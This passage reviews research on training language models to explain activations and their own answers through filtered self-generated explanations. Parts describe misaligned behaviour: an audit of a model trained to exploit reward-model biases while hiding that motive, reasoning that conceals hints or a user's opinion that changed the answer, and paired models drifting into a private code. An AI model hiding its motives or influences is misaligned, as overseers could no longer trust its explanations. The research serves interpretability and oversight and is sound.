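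Another measure is less closely related to the training score. The target model writes with a feature amplified, and a judge picks which of three sets of output fits the explanation. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the judge was right for 71.0% of SAEExplainer's explanations and 62.7% of the default labels, where guessing would give 33%. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, the judge was right for only 38.3% of SAEExplainer's explanations, and no other method exceeded 40%.

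To separate the stages, He and colleagues tested the generator after each one on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They report that the first DPO round raised generative accuracy by 26% and the judge's success rate by 5 points. The second round improved both again, by amounts that their discussion does not state. Its effect is easier to see in single features. For one that responds to HTML, the markup language of web pages, the explanations developed like this:

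- After training on the seed labels: "HTML tags and their attributes". None of the ten sentences succeeded.
- After round one: the opening tag for a table footnote. Again, none succeeded.
- After round two: the opening and closing tags for superscript text. All ten succeeded.

The second round used the same 5,000 features as the first. When the researchers tried 5,000 new features instead, halving the seed set to 5,000 labels to keep the total the same, the results were worse on every measure they compared. This is evidence against keeping the supervised stage short when its labels are poor. A generator whose input is a bare vector may gain more from the extra supervised training than it loses from the bad labels.

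### What a maximum-activation score favours

Text written from SAEExplainer's explanation of the feature for the Dart programming language activated that feature at 135.54, while the highest activation on record for it was 80.59. For a feature that responds to the word "Hates", the figures were 12.44 and 2.97.

He and colleagues take this as confirmation that the method has gone beyond its seed labels. It also suggests that an explanation can score higher by listing many triggers. The Dart explanation names the language, a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts, and a single sentence written from it contains nearly all of them. The text for the other feature is about someone making a list of films, and three of the titles contain "Hates". People rarely write like this, so an explanation can score very well without being the best description of where the feature is active in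 ordinary text.

The explanation for the "Hates" feature restricts it to film titles. Every text written from that explanation will contain both the word and a title, so the score can't show whether the title matters. Running the target model on "My brother hates Mondays" would help settle this.

An experiment that varied the number of candidates supports the same conclusion. As the number rose from two to six to ten, generative accuracy kept increasing, but the judge matched fewer explanations to the effects of amplifying the feature. He and colleagues conclude that selecting strongly for maximum activation produces narrower explanations that miss some of the feature's broader meaning.

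The human evaluation is more reassuring. Three people read an explanation and chose between two texts on similar subjects, one that activated the feature strongly and one that did not activate it at all. On average, they chose correctly for 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with the default labels, where guessing would give 25. Nobody had written these texts from an explanation, so listing many triggers did not help. An explanation that is too narrow could still score well because the activating texts came from the feature's strongest examples.

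### AVPO: recovering the text behind an activation

AVPO, a method Zhao and colleagues published in September 2026, gives the generator a different task. The generator receives the activation at the last token of a short text and tries to reproduce the text, which shows a reader what information the activation contains. This is a narrower kind of explanation, since even a perfect copy of the text wouldn't show how the target model interprets it.

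Suppose the text says that Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards. "An award ceremony was held" is true but leaves out nearly everything, and a fluent sentence that names the wrong host is a confabulation. The score has to penalise both. It combines a language model's answers to two questions, one about the overall meaning and one about a detail, with a measure of how closely the names and numbers match.

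For each activation, the researchers paired the best of the eight candidates with the worst if their scores were far enough apart. The table shows scores before the loop, after round one, and after the last round used (the fifth for Mistral with the Qwen generator, the fourth otherwise).

| Target model | Generator | Overall meaning | Details | Highly repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 0.415 → 0.480 → 0.593 | 0.500 → 0.541 → 0.624 | 0.6% → 16% → 28% |
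| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.346 → 0.443 → 0.625 | 0.433 → 0.501 → 0.623 | 1.5% → 11% → 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Same model | 0.438 → 0.497 → 0.572 | 0.508 → 0.550 → 0.602 | 0.3% → 30% → 56% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.363 → 0.472 → 0.637 | 0.460 → 0.534 → 0.640 | 0.5% → 2% → 30% |

Repeating the loop clearly improved results on its own score. When Qwen3-4B explained Llama, the average of the two measures rose by 0.083 in the first round and by another 0.152 over the next three, so about two-thirds of the gain came after round one. The final 0.624 is well above the 0.492 of the best existing method, which trains a model to answer questions about the activation directly. Qwen3-4B, the smaller generator, also finished slightly ahead of both target models explaining themselves.

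The repetition is a serious problem. When Mistral is its own generator, more than half of the final outputs are highly repetitive. For a patient with chest pain, the generator trained on Llama wrote, in part, "symptoms of painless symptoms, fever, and symptoms consistent with symptoms of". Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this by never using a highly repetitive candidate as the better one in a pair. Fine-tuning on the better candidates alone did not increase repetition in their experiments, so the repetition probably comes from DPO's comparison of better candidates with worse ones.

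The score may also encourage repetition. Outputs grew from 27 to 49 words when Llama explained itself, and restating a guess in several ways gives the model that answers the questions more wordings to choose from. The researchers picked the final round by its results on validation texts, but if the score does not penalize repetition, it will not stop the loop when repetition gets worse.

### Names, ages and other details

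Zhao and colleagues tested for confabulation on unfamiliar material using 250 one-sentence summaries about patients. The next table compares Llama as its own explanation generator, before expert iteration and after four rounds, with three methods that answer questions directly. The last column shows what a model could guess without any information about the patient.

| Share of summaries, or average score | Before the loop | After four rounds | Direct answering | No information |
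|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a name | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.00 |
| Correct name | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.00 |
| Age correct within two years | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.32–0.39 | 0.20 |
| Correct sex | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.70 |
| Main complaint | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.46–0.52 | 0.11 |
| One further finding | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.00 |

AVPO invents far fewer names than the other methods, but the loop didn't cause this, since the rate was already 0.06 after supervised training and rose slightly afterwards. Most of the difference probably comes from the task. A generator that rewrites a text can leave the name out, while a model that has to answer "What is the patient's name?" usually produces one.

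The loop made the explanations better at conveying the patient's main complaint, which depends on the overall meaning, but they lost other information. After four rounds, they were no more useful for identifying the patient's sex than no information. For a 67-year-old who could not sleep after her son's death, the earlier generator had described trouble swallowing. The later one correctly mentioned low mood and loss of interest, but called her "GD", which was not her name.

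GPT-4.1-mini, which was not used in training, graded the complaints and findings, and a program checked the names, ages and sexes. The gains and losses are therefore not just an artifact of the model that scored the candidates. The training score depended on only one detail per text, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that detail was rarely an age or a sex.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, used their reconstructor to score the explanations and did away with separate rounds. At every training step:

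1. The researchers take a batch of activations from one layer of the target model.
2. The generator writes several explanations of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector. The score is minus the squared distance between this vector and the original.
4. A policy-gradient update makes the higher-scoring explanations more likely.
5. The reconstructor takes a step of ordinary regression training, so that its vectors move closer to the originals.

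Because the reconstructor also learns during training, the same explanation may score higher later on as the reconstructor gets better at decoding it. A rise in the fraction of variance explained (FVE) can therefore come from better explanations, better decoding, or both, and FVE alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Training was unstable when the generator and reconstructor both started as copies of the target model, a natural choice because that model already processes its own activations. The generator receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word embedding. It has never seen such a vector in that position, so it writes nonsense, and the reconstructor has only nonsense to learn from. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the FVE rose, as one would expect if the two models were developing a private code.

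A supervised warm start fixed this. The researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to the cut. The generator learned to write the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Claude never saw the activations, so its summaries were rough guesses at what they might contain. Training on them still gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the initial generator helped keep the text readable.

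The researchers also tested whether explanations became more informative, using five tasks where they knew what the activation should contain. Training improved results for all three target models, though sometimes only a little. On a classification task, the score for explanations of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The share of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same, and the writing in the explanations got worse.

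The researchers' best evidence of faithfulness comes from changing an explanation and seeing what the target model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break suggested that the model would use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. In about half of the attempts, the model then ended the line with words such as "mouse" or "house". Some of these lines were odd, but the edit would be unlikely to work this often if the explanation had no connection to how the model chose its rhyme.

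### An audit with no access to the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried the explanations on a practical problem. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this motive. It had learned what reward models supposedly score highly from synthetic documents describing an invented Oxford study. An auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find out why the model behaved strangely.

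The explanations let agents find the cause without searching the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations for that response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic texts did not reliably help. Mentions of reward models generally became more frequent as training progressed, which suggests that they did not come only from the warm start.

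The result has limits:

- If the agents could search only the pretraining documents, searching was enough, and the explanations gave no benefit.
- The explanations helped agents find the underlying cause, but not significantly more of the individual habits.
- The researchers extended an existing grading scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is the kind of evidence these explanations provide. They checked the new scheme against 22 reports that they had graded by hand.
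- Generators trained on a later layer named specific biases but never mentioned reward models.

The generator also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so both had learned about the Oxford study. When an explanation names the study, the generator may be recalling it from its own training after some hint in the activation. This need not matter to an auditor looking for a lead, but it makes the explanation weaker evidence of what the activation contained.

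### How much comes from the seed and how much from the loop

Transluce's describer relies least on seed labels, since its prompt contains only one worked example. But retraining contributed less than sampling multiple candidates. The retrained describer reached the same quality with a third as many candidates, and Choi and colleagues still sampled 25 per neuron for their database.

SAEExplainer's loop greatly improved on its seed labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. On the two smaller target models, though, having Claude write the labels would have achieved 76% to 89% of the improvement in generative accuracy without any training. On Gemma-2-27B the share was only 42% at one layer and 25% at the other, so there the loop achieved gains that a better labeller could not. A useful next experiment would be to start the loop from Claude's labels. If the loop improves them as much as it improved GPT-4o-mini's,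 the gains come mostly from testing candidates on the target model, whereas a small improvement would mean that the loop was mainly correcting a weak labeller.

AVPO separates the effects of supervised training and the loop most clearly, because its supervised stage trains on the original texts, which contain no labelling errors. All later gains came from the loop, as did the repetition and the loss of information about ages. For this system, it is better to ask which information the score should help preserve than whether the loop works.

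For natural language autoencoders, the warm start accounted for roughly half of the final FVE and nearly all of the readability. The generator's explanations kept the layout of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, through the rest of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used checkpoints from different stages as starting points for models that answer questions about activations. The checkpoint from the end of the warm start sometimes gave better results than later ones, so training on the summaries alone had given the generator much of what it needed for that purpose.

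## Explaining a language model's own answers

A language model can itself explain why it gave an answer, which makes it both the target model and the explanation generator. Researchers have trained such models with two kinds of filter. One keeps an explanation if it leads to the correct answer. The other reruns the model on altered prompts and keeps an explanation if it fits the results.

### Keeping reasoning that reaches the right answer

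Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the answer filter to make a model better at reasoning, with the 2017 work on Hex as an inspiration. They needed a large set of questions with known answers, but only about ten worked examples. Each example included a *rationale*, a short written argument that leads to the answer. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes a rationale and then an answer for every question, with the worked examples in its prompt.
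2. A program compares the answer with the correct one and keeps the rationale if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers mark the correct answer in the prompt and have the model try again. If the new rationale ends in that answer, they add it to the training data and remove the mark from the question.
4. They fine-tune the original model on all the rationales that passed.

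The model gets a second attempt because it learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. Without the second attempt, the model would stop improving once it stopped solving new problems.

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, it scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers without rationales. The loop raised this to 68.8%, or 72.5% with second attempts. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times as large scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers. On school mathematics problems, training on answers alone gave 5.8%, and the loop with second attempts reached 10.7%, only 0.6 points more than without them.

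### What the answer filter lets through

In one common-sense question, Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the model had to choose where he might have been. In one run, it wrote that an airport is where people can wait for flights, then concluded that the answer was the train station. The rationale passed because the dataset lists "train station" as correct, although the reasoning supports a different option.

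In that run, some training examples included the marked answer, and the model seems to have learned that the marked option is always right. If so, the mark determined its answer, and the sentence about airports did not affect it.

Most rationales that a model writes after being given the answer are harder to spot. Suppose a question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the model chooses "fruit market". On the second attempt, with "grocery cart" marked as correct, it writes that a cart makes the most sense for holding groceries. The argument is good, but the model changed its answer because of the mark, and a faithful explanation would include that. Instead, the researchers delete the mark and train the model to give the argument as if it had found the answer that way.

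This makes sense when the goal is better reasoning, since the argument may help the model reach the right answer next time. But an explanation generator trained this way learns to leave out what determined its answer. The filter also rejects every explanation of a wrong answer, even if the explanation is faithful.

Neither drawing more candidates nor getting human approval solves the problem. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures, the model reached more correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and training on the results gave worse models. Crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationales above those it wrote before training, but they were judging how well each one justified the answer.

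### Rerunning the model without a hint

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and the model answers B. If deleting that sentence changes the answer to A, a faithful explanation should mention the professor. If the answer stays B, the explanation shouldn't cite the professor as a reason. This test applies whether or not B is correct.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses this test in a multi-round loop to train a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model answers each question with and without a hint. A simulator then reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the model answers without the hint.

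If the simulator is right, the reasoning passes. If not, the target model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence explicitly, with up to ten attempts to pass. The researchers then train the model to make the passing versions more likely and the failing ones less likely, for up to six rounds.

In one example, a user asks gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, whether it was unacceptable for her to eat the last donut, which her husband was saving for himself. She adds that she thinks it wasn't. The model answers no both before and after training, but yes when her opinion is left out. Before training, it describes the act as minor in its reasoning. After training, it writes that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but that it will adjust its response to match the user's view. A reader can predict from the second version, but not from the first, that the model would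 answer differently without the user's opinion.

On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator initially caught 12% of the answers that a hint had changed. After training it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The main measure combines the two rates:

G-mean = √(share of hint-driven answers caught × (1 − share of false alarms))

Hase and Potts report an overall gain of 35 points, much of which carried over to hints they had kept out of training. Rewriting also worked much better than sampling eight candidates to find one that passed. It reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while sampling without rewriting took more than ten hours.

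The gains were much smaller for other kinds of influence:

- Some hints argue against an option, such as a comment that marks it as incorrect. For these, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option.
- Instead of deleting a hint, the researchers also tried asking a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least". Training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that never saw the reasoning improved as well, so the model's answers had become easier to predict and its explanations deserved little of the credit.
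- Training on hints did not help with the related questions, or the other way round.

The model therefore seems to have learned to report one recognisable kind of influence on its answers. This is useful for catching flattery but is far from a general ability to explain its answers.

### Labels that go out of date

Training changes the target model when it is also the generator. After a round, the labels from the reruns describe a model that no longer exists. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied how much this matters. They train a model to answer a narrow question: if the hint were removed, would the answer change, and to what? The labels come from a single set of reruns before training. To keep the model close to the version that produced them, they add a penalty:

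loss = −log p(e | q) + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

Here e is the correct reply to the question q about the hint. The second term is the divergence between the model's ordinary answers before and during training, and λ sets its weight.

The behaviour of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, still changed somewhat. Surprisingly, its explanations matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, which the labels described. When the two behaviours differed and an explanation matched one of them, it matched the new one 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements that could depend on whether the story was told in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that could depend on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

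In a further test, the researchers replaced the labels at every training step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70% of the labels agreed and disappeared at 60%. Labels from a Llama model also produced the effect, though they agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, so the threshold is not firm. But the accuracy of the explanations fell from 88% to 69% when all the labels came from Llama. A loop can therefore probably run for some time without fresh reruns, as long as the model's behaviour doesn't change much.

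Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one task of this kind. They found that a model trained on hints could also describe the hint's effect on nonsense questions it had never seen, with 79.8% accuracy. But these questions had the same format as the exam questions, and it is still unclear whether broader training would generalise in the same way.

### Searching for causes that nobody planted

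In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which part of the prompt to change. A developer who sees a strange answer usually doesn't. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to search for the cause:

1. It runs the target model 10 or 30 times on each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A language model picks out an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it.
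3. An agent proposes possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and reruns the target model. A classifier applies the yes-or-no question to every response, which shows how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and a program drops investigations with low ratings.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

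The agent also ruled out other causes. Gemma still got the range wrong about 93% of the time without the surrounding code, and 73% of the time with a comment explaining the two parameters. When the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", it was wrong 57% of the time. The original parameter names evidently misled the model. A reader of the original response could have guessed this, but could just as easily have blamed the length of the script.

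Each investigation produces a written explanation and a set of measured results. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured results to evaluate models. They turn the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard claims in between. They need this gap because each measurement in the training data uses only ten responses, and two batches of ten can easily differ by 20 points by chance.

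With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, each investigation for training data cost about $0.90, so a set of 28,330 cost about $26,000. Many prompts yield nothing usable. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) ran the pipeline on 4,000 prompts with a newer Qwen model and got 4,520 training questions from 584 of them.

### Training on the investigations

Karvonen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by Opus. Because any improvement might come from copying a much stronger model, they also had the far larger Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself and then trained it on the results.

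This is in effect one round of expert iteration. The investigation takes the place of the tree search in Hex. With five to eight experiments and ten responses for each, it can find causes that the model could not reliably name by itself. Training then teaches the model to give the result without running the experiments.

The researchers tried two training targets. In the first, the model reads its own response and a proposed edit, then predicts, yes or no, whether the edit would change the behaviour. Training on this target improved both models in every setting, including conversations from an automated safety-testing tool and hints, which the training had not targeted. On the held-out investigations, both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

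In the second, the model has to explain its own behaviour, which is what a developer would want. It learns to write a report of the causes, the experiments that support them and the explanations that the experiments ruled out. This generalised to hints only for the larger model, whose accuracy at crediting the hint only when it changed the answer rose from 0.59 to 0.68. The table shows how often each model credited a hint. A perfect model would score 0% where the hint had no effect and 100% where it changed the answer.

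| Model and task | User's opinion: no effect | User's opinion: changed answer | Exam hint: no effect | Exam hint: changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, yes or no, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, yes or no, trained | 9% | 82% | 53% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B, explanation, untrained | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, explanation, trained | 82% | 84% | 58% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, yes or no, untrained | 0% | 0% | 1% | 19% |
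| Qwen3.5-397B, yes or no, trained | 0% | 11% | 1% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, explanation, untrained | 0% | 0% | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, explanation, trained | 31% | 61% | 29% | 70% |

After training, Qwen3-8B's explanations attributed its answer to the user's opinion more than 80% of the time, whether or not the opinion had changed the answer. In cases where it had, the rate rose from 1% to 84%, so testing only those cases would have made the training look successful. The larger model partly learned to distinguish opinions that changed its answer from those that didn't, but its explanations still cited about 30% of the opinions that had no effect.

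The larger model had the opposite problem and rarely answered yes, even after training. Its yes-or-no answers were therefore only about 64% accurate across the two kinds of hint, slightly below the 68% for its explanations. It ranked the cases better than this accuracy suggests, and a lower threshold for answering yes would have caught more of the hints that mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues also measured counterfactual simulatability on new investigations. Five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits with and without the model's explanation. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. These explanations named specific edits confidently but were often wrong. The strongest simulators could already predict well from the conversation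 alone, so a wrong explanation could reduce their accuracy more.

If simulatability is the score in a loop, confident explanations of this kind could pass the filter when the simulator is weak, while a strong simulator would reject many of them. Karvonen and colleagues did not run a second round, so nobody knows whether selecting explanations this way would have corrected the problem.

### The test for privileged self-knowledge

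A model that predicts its own behaviour may have some access to its internal state that outsiders lack, or it may have learned from the training data how it tends to behave, as any other model could. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers train two models on the same data about how one of them behaves. If that model has privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than the other model.

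Karvonen and colleagues ran this test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 23,944 examples each time. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Li and colleagues had reported evidence of such an advantage when they trained the same two models to predict the effect of removing a hint. In their experiment, Qwen explained both models better than Llama did, but each model explained itself better than it explained the other.

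The reason for the disagreement is unclear. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, and that a model may have to learn its general habits before it can use any private information. Learning those habits would take longer with varied behaviours than with a single kind of hint.

Guo and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence for self-knowledge. Their models' explanations tracked changes in behaviour that the labels did not reflect. They also replaced some of the model's activations and measured the effect on its answers and explanations. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model partly reuses the computation behind its answers when it explains them, at least for hints.

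An explainer could also get information from inside the model through tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues showed Opus 4.8 conversations with Gemma-3-27B and asked it whether particular edits would change Gemma's behaviour. From the conversation alone, Opus scored 0.814 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.808 with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder and 0.812 with sparse autoencoder features.

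The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause for three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Knowing what an activation represents was therefore not enough to tell which words in the prompt had produced the answer.

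## When filtering improves the labels and when it reinforces errors

SAEExplainer's second round of training replaced a useless description of an HTML feature with one that worked every time. AVPO's later rounds made its generator repeat itself and lose information about patients' ages. Both generators learned from their own text, and it is not obvious why that should ever help. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) relates this puzzle to the data-processing inequality, which implies that self-training cannot create information the model doesn't already have.

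The filter can give an explanation generator new information. Suppose the filter reruns the paper classifier with the word "policy" removed from the paper and keeps an explanation only if it correctly predicted the result. Each decision to keep or reject an explanation then provides at most one bit of information about the classifier. Eight candidate explanations for each of 5,000 papers provide up to 40,000 bits, and the retrained generator may be able to use some of this information on papers it wasn't trained on.

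A judge model that never consults the classifier adds nothing of this kind. Training on its choices can still help, because a model may score a good answer highly even if it seldom generates that answer. Huang, Block and colleagues analyse a version in which a response's score is the probability the model assigns to it. This is easy to compute for any given response, but finding the most probable response can be intractable. They use *sharpening* to mean training that moves a model towards the responses it scores highest. In tests with seven models on six tasks, taking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often worked better than the usual method of picking the most probable token at each step.

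Sharpening is risky for explanations. If the generator already tends to write "the abstract describes an agent learning from rewards" because it sounds right, sharpening will make it write this almost every time, whether or not the classifier used the abstract.

### How each round changes the odds

Suppose a share p of the candidates are faithful. Faithful candidates pass the filter at rate a and unfaithful ones at rate b. The faithful share among the pseudo-labels is then

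p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Dividing this by the unfaithful share, (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b), gives a simpler formula:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (a / b) × p / (1 − p)

If the retrained generator writes faithful explanations as often as they appear in its training data, each round multiplies the odds of a faithful explanation by a/b.

Suppose 40% of the generator's explanations are faithful (p = 0.4), and the filter passes 80% of the faithful ones (a = 0.8) and 40% of the unfaithful ones (b = 0.4). The odds that an explanation is faithful start at 0.67 and double every round, to 1.33, 2.67 and 5.33, so the faithful share rises from 0.40 to 0.57, 0.73 and 0.84. A stricter filter with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.05 would raise the faithful share just as much, but it would need eight times as many candidates to produce the same number of pseudo-labels. If a and b are equal, filtering doesn't change the share,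 and if b is larger, every round lowers it.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Every explanation is either faithful or unfaithful, although faithfulness is really a matter of degree.
- The pass rates are the same for all inputs and stay the same from round to round.
- There are enough candidates for chance not to matter, and the retrained generator reproduces the mixture in its training data.

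Constant pass rates are the least realistic of these. The generator changes in every round, and so do the errors it makes.

### An error that the filter prefers

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the generator makes two kinds of error. Ordinary errors, such as citing a word that isn't in the paper, affect 55% of candidates, and 20% of these pass the filter. Another 5% of candidates argue well for the label but give reasons the classifier didn't use, and 90% of these pass. The remaining 40% are faithful, and 60% of these pass.

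| Rounds completed | Faithful | Ordinary errors | Preferred errors | Share of candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

At the start, the filter passes 60% of faithful explanations and only 26% of unfaithful ones, so a test before training would suggest that it works well. But as the filter removes ordinary errors, the errors it tends to pass make up more of what is left. The pass rate for unfaithful explanations rises to 40% after one round and 65% after two, and from then on they pass more often than faithful ones. After six rounds, the errors the filter tends to pass are more common than faithful explanations.

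The overall pass rate rises in every round, with no jump or pause when the faithful share starts to fall. Each round gives more weight to the candidates that pass most often, so the pass rate can't fall. The same happens on inputs kept out of training, so a developer who continues as long as held-out scores improve would train past the best generator. The faithful share grows only while faithful candidates pass more often than the average candidate, which in this example means while the overall pass rate is below 0.60. To use that as a stopping rule, the developer would have to know the pass rate of faithful candidates, which can't be determined from the overall score.

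### Good candidates have to exist

Huang, Block and colleagues measure how hard the best responses are to find with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over inputs of 1 / p(best response | input)

In their main analysis, the best response is the one to which the original model assigns the highest probability. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C.

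The hardest inputs dominate this average. If the best explanation has a probability of 10% for half of the inputs and 0.1% for the other half, C is (10 + 1,000) / 2 = 505. Raising the probability to 100% for the easy half would lower C only to 500.5, while raising it from 0.1% to 1% for the hard half would lower C to 55. A better seed for the hard inputs can therefore save a lot of sampling.

The theory also supports drawing more candidates for some inputs than for others, since a version of the method that does this needs fewer samples in total. Methods that deliberately explore unlikely responses can sometimes avoid the dependence on C, but the proof relies on further assumptions about the models.

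### The filter has to add something

A generator can produce good candidates without being able to identify them. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, a problem with exact answers. Its first choice was correct to within 1% for 20.2% of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4%. But the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%, so using the model's own probabilities to choose among the 50 was no better than taking its first choice.

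Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the benefit of filtering the *generation-verification gap*. It is the average quality of the outputs after filtering minus the average quality before. In the simple model with one kind of error, this is

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

For p = 0.4, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, filtering raises the share of good candidates from 0.40 to 0.57, a gap of 0.17. The gap is zero if the filter keeps good and bad candidates at the same rate, and it shrinks towards zero when nearly all candidates are good or nearly all are bad.

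Song and colleagues measured how much filtering improved accuracy when language models judged their own answers. Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered 14% to 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering added less than one percentage point at every size, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Small sudoku puzzles are easier to check than to solve. The largest model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering added 17 percentage points. The smaller models gained nothing, apparently because checking a sudoku was too hard for them.

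A judge that sees only the paper, the label and the explanation has little basis for checking which word made the classifier choose that label, because the answer isn't in anything the judge reads.

A model that is better at a task is not always better at selecting training examples for it. Feng and colleagues had a Llama-2 model summarise news articles and used a fine-tuned Llama-3 model, which wrote better summaries, to select training examples. Its selections were about as useful as random ones, while training on Llama-2's selections produced a model better than the original. The researchers had measured how well each selector separated good summaries from bad ones, and this predicted how the selectors ranked. Developers could run the same test on an explanation filter before starting the training loop, using cases where the cause of the output is known, such as answers that change when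 a planted hint is removed.

The filter doesn't have to be very accurate. In the eigenvalue experiments, Feng and colleagues used filters that kept every correct answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. With no filter, a new model trained on 10 million generated examples did worse than the generator, which had learned from 200,000 real ones. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. The new model matched the generator when the filter rejected a little under half of the wrong answers.

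The filter has to keep selecting outputs that are better than the generator's average, even as that average rises. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics problems, the gap in quality between filtered and unfiltered outputs fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models of all sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In separate tests with a fixed judge, the gap was smaller for more capable generators, whose mistakes are harder to detect.

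Combining judgements can help because different checks miss different errors. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three ways of asking for a judgement each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and requiring an answer to pass all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. If two checks make independent mistakes, their ratios a/b multiply, so two checks with a ratio of 2 each are as good as one with a ratio of 4, though fewer candidates pass.

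Some of the improvement after retraining may come from learning the output format rather than from the filter selecting better examples. Two of the models that Song and colleagues trained became more accurate than their filtered training data after one round because they had learned to give answers in the required format. An explanation generator could improve in the same way by learning a layout that the scoring program parses more easily.

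### Errors that the generator can learn to make

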